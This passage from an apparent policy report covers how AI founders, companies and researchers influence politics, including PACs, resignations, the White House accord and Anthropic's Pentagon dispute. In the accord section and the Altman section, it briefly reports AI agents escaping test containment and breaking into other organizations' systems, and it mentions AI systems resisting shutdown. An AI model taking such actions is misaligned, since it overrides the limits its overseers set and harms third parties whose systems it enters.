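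Anthropic's employees can give to candidates directly. In April 2026 the company also set up AnthroPAC, which collects voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and plans to support candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). With its own PAC, Anthropic is now involved in politics as well as policy.

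### Researchers who speak, resign or run

Individual researchers have fewer resources, but they can have more credibility because they are not asking for rules on behalf of a company. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted responsibly. At 75, with a secure reputation, he could leave more easily than most researchers.

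Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, was a university professor, so he did not have to resign. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, alongside Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and later led an international scientific report on AI safety for governments. MIRI counted Hinton's and Bengio's warnings among the events that made policymakers take extinction risk seriously.

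Their prestige did not guarantee the laws they wanted. Both men supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. LeCun, who shared their award and worked at Meta at the time, opposed the bill, so legislators who wanted to follow the leading experts had to choose between them.

Less famous researchers take bigger risks. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares. Kokotajlo and others then published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise safety concerns publicly.

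Resigning does not always leave someone free to talk. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." When someone asked whether the company's practices had become worse than he expected, he said confidentiality agreements limited his answer, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and explained her objections in *The New York Times*. Anthropic's framework would prohibit retaliation against employees who report in good faith to the government, but it does not clearly protect those who go to the press.

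Alex Bores, who had studied computer science and worked at the data company Palantir, took the most demanding route and won a seat in the New York legislature in 2022. There he wrote the RAISE Act and could bargain over its wording, whereas a witness can only advise. But he could not stop Governor Hochul from weakening the bill before she signed it.

In February 2026, during his unsuccessful campaign for Congress, he published an eight-point plan for federal AI policy. He called for restoring the independent safety testing from the original RAISE Act and applying it nationally, for talks with China and other countries developing AI, and for a way to shut down AI development if it became catastrophic. Even if he had won, he would have needed 218 votes to pass any of it in the House.

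Bores had more political experience than Carrick Flynn but, like Flynn, he relied on distant supporters. Three quarters of his donations came from outside New York, many from wealthy people concerned about AI safety, according to Transformer. By the end of 2025, one super PAC supporting him had received all its money from a single Anthropic employee. Such donations let a candidate stand up to the industry's opposition but also make it easier to portray him as the candidate of another part of the industry.

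### Do the rules burden rivals?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He repeated the charge in August 2026 and said an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses.

In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and help smaller ones. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its strictest duties, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. The 2026 framework has similar limits. Startups are also among Anthropic's most important customers, so driving them out of business would cost it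 money.

The costs look small for companies above those limits. Green-Lowe argued that a developer able to spend $1 billion on computing can spend $1 million on an audit. Delay could be a far greater burden. Sacks warned that models would wait in long queues for approval while China moved ahead. This is a fair objection to Amodei's comparison with aircraft, which need approval before they can carry passengers. It applies less to the detailed framework, which would mostly let an agency act against violations rather than approve every model in advance.

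Sacks has a better case on open-weight models. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can restrict it on government orders, but nobody can reliably recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A rule that treats both kinds of developer equally on paper could therefore be much harder for open-weight developers to follow. Anthropic keeps its leading models closed, so it would benefit if the rules discouraged open-weight ones.

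The issue became more pressing in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheap open-weight model nearly as good as the best American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter against restricting open-weight models. Quartz (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed later but Anthropic did not. Amodei denied that he was using safety to protect his business. He says he wants rules that allow open-weight models and address their particular risks, but it is unclear how an agency would withdraw a dangerous one.

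The two-company example shows that Anthropic could be sincere and still benefit. Suppose it already spends on safety and its rival doesn't, so Anthropic earns 4 and the rival earns 12. An effective law would make both companies spend on safety, and each would earn 10. Anthropic would gain 6 and its rival would lose 2. Anthropic's critics are right to see a commercial interest, but the law could still be good for the public if the safety spending prevents serious harm.

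Anthropic's record on SB 1047 fits neither picture perfectly. The company asked for changes to the bill and then gave it only qualified support, although a company trying to burden its rivals might have welcomed a stricter law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that Anthropic used general warnings about excessive regulation against a narrowly targeted bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones close to companies' existing practices had become law. A company can support laws like those without giving up much, so its support is weak evidence of sacrifice. Supporting a government power to block its own models is stronger evidence, provided the company still supports that power when a bill is close to passing.

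### Why not stop building?

Some critics ask why a company that thinks AI could kill large numbers of people keeps building it. Amodei calls the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing down, "fundamentally untenable." He argues that if one company stopped, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He wants export controls to hold those countries back for a few years so that democracies have time to build more carefully.

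Mowshowitz thinks this commits Anthropic to the race and rules out too many possible responses. He also quotes Harlan Stewart, who objects that AI companies demand definitive proof of disaster before they will change course, when they should have to show that their projects are safe. Amodei does say that a credible risk is enough to justify significant burdens. But he wants better evidence before governments impose the most burdensome measures, and that evidence may come too late to act on.

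If Anthropic stopped alone, it would give up revenue and influence, and its rivals might barely slow down. It might also lose the ability to find dangers in its own models and show them to governments, as it did with Mythos. But Hinton and Bengio influenced the debate without running a frontier company. Amodei's argument also has the same weakness as Altman's case for founding OpenAI, which is that every rival can use it.

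None of this explains why the companies could not slow down together. In his policy on chips, Amodei assumes that the United States can gain a few years over China, and he is willing to use some of that lead to build more carefully. He disagrees with MIRI partly about how much of the lead to use, and partly about whether China would accept an agreement that left nobody ahead. Anthropic could test the second point by promising to stop if its main rivals also stopped under an agreement that governments could verify, and it would lose little if they refused.

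## Working with presidents and ministries instead of legislatures

The Commerce Department sets the export controls that Amodei relies on and can change them without a vote in Congress. The executive branch also runs the military, buys software and issues some of the permits that data centers need. Many founders therefore spend less time on legislators than on presidents, ministers and their senior staff, whom they meet, advise and sell to. Some take government posts themselves.

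Technologists are drawn to working with presidents and ministries mainly because they can act faster than legislatures. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to accelerate scientific research with AI and government data. The next month, 24 technology companies signed memorandums of understanding at the end of a meeting with the energy secretary and the White House science adviser, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. By then, a bill introduced on the same day as the order might still have been waiting for its first hearing.

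Expertise may also matter more in the executive branch. Green-Lowe thought a congressional staffer might have 20 or 30 minutes for each AI proposal, while a defense official choosing between two AI systems can test both for weeks. And much national security work is secret, so the executive would handle most of it even if Congress were faster.

### Karp and Zamiska's argument

*The Technological Republic* (2025), by Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, makes the fullest case for this route. Karp co-founded and runs Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies, spy agencies and businesses, and Zamiska is an executive there.

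Karp and Zamiska begin with the 1940s and the Cold War, when scientists such as Vannevar Bush worked closely with presidents and public money built much of the early technology industry. Later engineers turned to online advertising, photo sharing and food delivery. Karp and Zamiska think this happened partly because the engineers no longer felt they belonged to a national project. They argue that AI will determine which countries are militarily strong, and that America's adversaries will not wait for the country to finish debating the ethics. They conclude that Silicon Valley's engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to help defend the country, and they want an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build military AI.

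Google is one of the main companies Karp and Zamiska criticize. In 2018, it dropped a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. They think the country can argue about whether to send soldiers into danger, but that engineers should give those soldiers the best tools either way.

The history is right about public money but understates the role of Congress, which created the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission. Palantir's rise also depended on legislation. In 2016 it sued the Army for refusing to consider its product, citing a 1994 law that requires agencies to prefer commercial products where possible. It won, and in 2019 the Army chose its software for a major intelligence system. Palantir also has an interest in the argument, since governments supplied more than half of its revenue in 2024.

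The hardest question for the book is what a company should do if it wants to help the military but objects to particular uses of its technology. Anthropic faced this question a year after the book came out.

### Musk in and out of favor

Elon Musk has gone further than any other founder in working through the executive branch. He spent more than $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to help Trump. Trump then brought him into the White House to lead a cost-cutting effort called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Congress had not created. As a special government employee, Musk did not need Senate confirmation.

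Within weeks, DOGE's staff had gained access to federal payment systems and helped dismantle the main foreign aid agency. But this speed also made mistakes more likely, and Musk's skill at building rockets evidently did not help him judge which federal employees were needed. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed several hundred people who worked on nuclear weapons, then reversed most of the dismissals within days. Musk had talked during the campaign about saving $2 trillion. When he left at the end of May, DOGE claimed to have saved about $175 billion, and reporters had found large errors in its list of savings, including an $8 million contract listed as $8 billion.

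Within days of leaving the White House, Musk attacked Trump's tax and spending bill because it would increase the deficit. On June 5 Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Tesla lost about $150 billion in market value that day. Congress passed the bill anyway. Musk had worked in the White House for four months and made the largest donations of the election, but he did not have much influence over a law that needed 50 senators.

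Trump did not carry out the threat. The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that most were essential to the Pentagon and NASA. Musk announced a new party in July 2025 but shelved it within months, returned to events at the White House, and resumed funding Republicans. In January 2026 he gave $10 million to support a Republican Senate candidate in Kentucky. His recovery was partly due to rockets that the government could not easily buy elsewhere, an advantage few founders have.

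### Investors and Altman at the White House

David Sacks stayed in favor longer, and he remained a partner in his venture capital firm while working for the administration. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Scott Kupor, the firm's managing partner, became head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Palantir's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer.

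An adviser can pursue through the president what Congress refuses to pass. After the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws, Sacks pressed for an executive order with a similar purpose, and Trump signed one in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

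Altman harshly criticized Trump in 2016, but he gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund. The day after the inauguration, he stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers. Musk, who was suing Altman and had just joined the administration, said publicly that Stargate's backers did not have the money. Trump kept supporting the project, so Altman kept his access despite the criticism from Musk, who had even more access at the time.

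There were limits to what Altman could gain from his access. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. Unlike praise or a photograph with the president, such guarantees could have cost the government billions. After a public backlash, Sacks said there would be no federal bailout for AI, and Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers.

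### The accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not for systems far more capable than people. Musk signed for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's super PAC the year before.

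Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up for frontier models:

- controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as unauthorized access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
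- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, though its measures could still become law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

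The accord responded to real incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The four layers are sensible responses to such failures, but the accord mostly describes who should check whom. It sets no penalty for skipping the checks and gives the government no way to stop a release if the checks reveal something alarming.

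Tom Wheeler (2026), who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, makes a similar criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objecting that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

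Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists other members, including Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and plans to consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

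By mid-October the task force had started work under a 120-day deadline and told AI laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A president cannot give a task force new power to fine companies, but its members have powers of their own. The Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, which might include one that advertises safety audits it never carries out. The Pentagon can stop buying from a supplier, and had already shown that it would do much more than that.

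### When Anthropic refused

Anthropic willingly signed an agreement with the Pentagon in 2025, but its terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to seek contracts that allowed any lawful use. After months of negotiation failed, he gave Anthropic a deadline in late February to drop its restrictions, and Amodei refused. Anthropic held that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

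On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Croxton (2026) writes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

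OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Altman said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance, although it allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. After criticism, he had the surveillance wording strengthened and admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy." Anthropic's refusal therefore hurt the Pentagon less than it would have if Anthropic's main rivals had also refused.

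Hegseth formally designated Anthropic in March under two laws, and the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that officials had wanted to punish the company publicly because they considered its criticism of them arrogant (Fortune, *Judge*, 2026). She saw no clear reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. But her order let the Pentagon stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

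The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case on September 25. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported more AI regulation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges took seriously Hegseth's fear of AI models shutting down mid-operation.

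| Government measure | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk label under a 2018 supply chain law | Washington appeals court | Judges upheld it, 2–1 |
| Risk label under a second law | San Francisco | Judge Lin struck it down |
| Trump's government-wide ban | San Francisco | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | San Francisco | Judge Lin blocked it |

The military and its contractors therefore still cannot use Claude in the Pentagon's systems, but contractors can do unrelated business with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

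The two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. A model can fail a soldier because its developer trained it to refuse certain tasks, even if the developer never intends sabotage. That risk is a good reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker reason for a government-wide ban or for telling contractors to cut all ties with the company.

The majority's view that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the risks is close to Karp and Zamiska's. It is somewhat persuasive because nobody elected Amodei to decide how the United States fights. But voters also elect Congress, which could set rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons that would apply to every supplier and remain in place when the defense secretary changes.

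Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, but the company was large enough to survive. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A startup with the Pentagon as its main customer could hardly have waited six months for a ruling. Anthropic also kept its access to Trump after refusing. Amodei met with him to sign the accord four days after losing in the appeals court.

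### Britain, France and China

British prime ministers have relied heavily on technologists for advice about AI. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead a new AI taskforce with £100 million, two months after Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI." The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the startup investor Entrepreneur First, helped organize Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park. He then wrote an AI plan for Sunak's Labour successor, Keir Starmer, who in January 2025 agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations.

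One of those recommendations, which needed Parliament's consent, was to reform copyright rules so that developers could train AI on published work more easily. Musicians and writers campaigned against the government's preferred version, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose which works they used. The Lords eventually gave way, but ministers stopped calling their version of the reform their preferred option. Clifford had persuaded the prime minister within a few months, but the government still faced opposition from people who felt they had not been consulted.

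In France, the AI company Mistral has had close ties to the government from the start. Cédric O, who was President Emmanuel Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022, became an adviser and shareholder when Mistral launched in 2023 and later helped it lobby over the EU's AI Act. In September 2023, he and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined a government committee on generative AI. Macron has urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, and the company signed a framework agreement with the armed forces ministry at the end of 2025.

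Mistral's position is more secure than that of most American companies because France has few alternatives if it wants a domestic supplier of frontier models. That makes it hard for a minister to punish the company, just as it was hard for Trump to punish SpaceX. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the fight over Claude could not have happened the same way in Europe. But Macron cannot run again in 2027, and his successor may be less enthusiastic about Mistral.

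Chinese founders often hold official positions, but they have much less room to disagree. Robin Li of the search company Baidu served on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government. Pony Ma of Tencent and Lei Jun of Xiaomi have been delegates to the National People's Congress, which is formally a legislature but has never voted down a government bill. Founders can use these seats to propose policies that fit the Communist Party's aims, such as support for AI research.

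The case of Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, shows how risky open criticism can be. In a speech in Shanghai on October 24, 2020, he accused China's banks of having a "pawnshop" mentality and complained that regulators were stifling innovation. Ten days later, the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have raised more than $34 billion, then the most of any listing. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April, and he gave up control of Ant in 2023. Regulators were also worried about Ant's lending, which had grown quickly with little of its own money at risk, so the speech may have only hastened a crackdown.

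In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. Ma had taken more than four years to regain some favor, while Musk did so much faster. The comparison with Anthropic is less flattering to China, because Anthropic publicly criticized the US government, sued it, won one of its two cases, and still completed its own stock market listing in November 2026.

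### Scrutiny and staying power

These cases support the objection that access depends on a leader's favor, though companies that a government cannot replace are safer. Direct access is also hard for outsiders to examine, because a founder's conversations with a president may never appear in a lobbying filing. During DOGE's first weeks, a White House official told a court that Musk did not run DOGE and had no formal authority to make decisions, while Trump publicly described him as in charge. Someone who wanted to challenge DOGE's decisions could not easily find out who had made them.

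The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires committees with outside members to hold open meetings and release their records. It exempts groups made up only of federal officials, so it probably does not cover the Super Intelligence Force. The task force can consult AI companies in private, whereas a company testifying before Congress usually has to make its case in public and hear critics respond.

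Supporters can reply that officials need private conversations because companies will not discuss security flaws or unreleased models in front of competitors. That is a good reason to keep technical details confidential, but not to hide which companies officials met or what the companies asked for.

The gains founders make with one administration may not outlast it. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. A later president could drop the accord and dissolve the task force just as quickly. Laws are harder to undo, as the state AI laws that survived Trump's order show.

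Executive work can last when it creates an institution that the next government finds useful. Britain's AI institute outlived the Conservative government that founded it. The American one, which Biden's administration set up inside the Commerce Department, also survived the change of president. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

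## What explains who engages: views, interests, training and pressure from staff

Founders and researchers usually explain their political choices by what they think is good for AI and the public. These explanations may be sincere but incomplete. A founder who opposes regulation on principle may also profit from its absence, and an executive who changes course may be giving in to pressure from staff. Surveys, donation records and the dates when people changed positions help separate these causes.

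### What technology founders believe

The best evidence on founders' views comes from Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra's *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They drew a random sample of people listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives on Crunchbase, a database of the technology industry. In the last week of February 2017 they tried to survey 4,245 of them, and 691 responded. Removing the 88 who were neither US citizens nor residents left 603. Most were millionaires, and the typical respondent ran a company with about 100 employees. The sample had too few founders of failed companies, probably because their email addresses no longer worked.

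For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 party donors and 1,636 members of the public that week. About 70 of the latter were millionaires.

Most founders were Democrats, and 75 percent had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, while 9 percent had supported Trump. They were liberal on nearly everything except regulation. Ninety-six percent supported same-sex marriage, and 82 percent wanted universal health care even if it raised taxes. But 82 percent also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors.

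The researchers also asked people to choose among four combinations of two policies, taxing the wealthy to fund social programs and tightly regulating business:

| Group | Tax and regulate | Tax, don't regulate | Regulate, don't tax | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 18% | 60% | 3% | 19% |
| Democratic donors | 63% | 35% | 1% | 2% |
| Republican donors | 3% | 21% | 2% | 75% |
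| Millionaires in the general public | 32% | 30% | 9% | 29% |

Barbrook and Cameron's description of Silicon Valley as libertarian fits these founders' views on regulation but not on taxes. Among the founders, 24 percent wanted a government that did nothing except provide defense and police, compared with 44 percent of Democrats in the general public.

Founders' opposition to regulation seems to extend beyond rules that cost their own industry money. Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group they surveyed whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93 percent approved of Uber's practice and 96 percent approved of the florists'. Most of the public, in both parties, thought the florists were being unfair. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating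 finance, health insurance and oil, by about the same margin as for technology products.

This is good evidence that founders were not just defending the technology industry, but weaker evidence against self-interest in general, because any business owner benefits from being free to set prices. A 2018 survey of Stanford undergraduates partly addresses that objection. Among computer science students, 57 percent chose to tax the wealthy without tightly regulating business, compared with 39 percent of biology students. Few of the computer science students can have owned companies. They may have been thinking of their future careers, but if they expected to get rich, they also had a reason to oppose taxes on the wealthy, which most of them supported.

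The survey predates the industry's political changes around 2024 and asked about drones, self-driving cars and Internet data but not frontier AI. Nobody seems to have repeated it on the same scale since Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, so it is unclear how many ordinary founders moved with them. Still, the results make such a move less surprising. Founders agreed with Democrats on most issues but with Republican donors on regulation, and regulation became more important to them once the Biden administration started writing rules for AI.

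Opposition to regulation led Thiel to conclude that libertarians should escape politics, but it led Andreessen and Horowitz to conclude that they should pay for campaigns, so it does not by itself explain who enters politics. The threat of new rules better explains when they enter. Andreessen Horowitz announced its support for candidates in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Microsoft similarly built up its Washington office around the time the government sued it.

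### What engineers learn at college

Many technologists never choose a side, and their education may be one reason. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, the sociologist Erin Cech (2014) followed more than 300 students who entered engineering programs in 2003 at MIT, Olin College, Smith College and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. She surveyed them during college and again 18 months after graduation, asking how important they found their professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness.

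Their concern for these things fell significantly during their degrees and did not recover when they started work. Cech offered three explanations. Engineers learn to think of political and social questions as separate from real engineering. They also learn to value technical skills above social ones, so understanding the public seems less important than understanding the machine. And many believe society already rewards people on merit, so they see injustice as the result of personal failure and find little in it for engineers to fix.

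Students who thought their programs emphasized ethics and social issues tended to care more about public welfare. That fits Cech's account, but students who already cared may have noticed more of the ethics teaching. The study also covered only four colleges, two of them very small, so its findings may not apply to the whole profession.

Her findings are hard to reconcile with the Stanford survey, in which computer science students were more liberal than other college-educated Democrats on every issue except regulation. Engineers may keep their political opinions but stop seeing them as relevant to their work. An engineer could then vote for higher taxes on the rich and still think that the effect of her employer's model on the job market is a matter for the policy team.

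### What AI researchers want, and whom they fund

AI researchers are less hostile to regulation than the founders of 2017 were. In late 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences, for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of these experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of all adults. But 56 percent of the experts also worried more that government regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far, almost the same as the public's 58 percent.

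Among experts at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. People may adopt their employer's view, or those who distrust companies may choose to stay in universities, but a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Most researchers also accept some public duty. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being shut down. Many researchers evidently feel responsible for the risks without having studied the arguments, which may be one reason so few lobby.

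Donation records show what a small, rich minority of employees does. *Transformer* counted 302 donations by Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, by the end of March 2026. The average donor gave more than $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. These records miss some small gifts and sometimes list the wrong employer. *Transformer* found one donor listed at OpenAI who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

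In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the critic Molly White said that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Her description fits the companies' leaders better than their employees. Mission Local examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that 45 Anthropic employees gave Alex Bores a total of $254,000, while 16 OpenAI employees gave him $86,000. Staff at both companies also supported Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 1047, which OpenAI's leaders had opposed. One Google DeepMind software engineer gave $250,000 to Public First.

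Commercial interest explains little of what the OpenAI donors did, since stricter rules could slow their employer and make their shares less valuable. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave at least $428,000 to candidates and super PACs that favored AI safeguards, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. *Transformer* suggests that effective altruism, along with salaries high enough to allow large gifts, may have influenced many of the donors at both companies. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these workers have strong opinions, information, money and presumably job security, a combination that most employees of technology companies lack.

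### Altman's two testimonies

If interests drive what leaders say about regulation, their positions should change when their interests do. The best-known test is Altman's Senate testimony on May 16, 2023, when he told a Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke a license if a developer broke safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. He asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source projects.

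On May 8, 2025, Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, its chairman, asked him how harmful it would be to copy the European Union with a heavy-handed system of prior approval. He said it would be "disastrous." He preferred a single, light federal framework and said it would be hard to comply with 50 different sets of state rules.

There are innocent explanations for the change. A license for a few extremely powerful systems is narrower than the European-style process Cruz described, so Altman could consistently support one and oppose the other. Hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT by 2025 without a catastrophe. DeepSeek had also shown that Chinese developers were closer behind than many Americans thought, which made any delay riskier.

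The explanation based on self-interest is that OpenAI had less to lose from licensing in 2023, when it led the field and a license requirement might have held back companies trying to catch up. By 2025 it had cheaper competitors and was planning enormous data centers, so waiting for approval would have hurt it more. Altman had also become friendlier to Trump. He gave $200,000 to Biden's 2024 campaign, but after Trump announced Stargate, Altman wrote that watching him more carefully had "really changed my perspective", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*.

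OpenAI's own safety tests make it less likely that Altman changed his position on licensing because of the evidence on risk. In February 2025 the company reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which gave him more reason to want licensing than he had in 2023. Altman may have thought competition with China outweighed this. Or he may have told each committee roughly what it wanted to hear, since senators from both parties were asking how to regulate AI in 2023 and the chairman was asking how to avoid regulating it in 2025.

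The company's position has since changed again. In September 2026 its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Two months earlier OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents had escaped containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This time the evidence of danger and the public mood both favored regulation, so we can't tell from the change which mattered more to OpenAI.

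### How staff gained bargaining power

Staff pressure is a separate cause because it can make leaders act against both their opinions and their interests. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) explained this pressure using research on labor bargaining. Each side's power depends on how much it can harm the other side if that side refuses a deal, and how much harm it can bear itself.

Belfield found that most conditions favored AI workers. Their employers' products needed constant maintenance, and companies that sold to the public had to worry about bad publicity. Skilled researchers were scarce, so replacing them was slow and expensive. Estimates of the world's supply ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people. AI workers also seemed willing to act. In a small British survey, 16 percent of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society,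 compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. But few AI workers belonged to unions, and nondisclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they left.

His main example was Project Maven, Google's contract with the Pentagon to analyze drone footage. Employees learned of it early in 2018, and in April about 3,000 of them signed a letter opposing it, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war." Some resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

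Belfield compared the employees to a third player with a veto in what managers and the government had thought was a two-player game. But protest did not give employees a permanent say. Within two months of the Maven decision, they discovered that Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. Two of them called fighting one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole."

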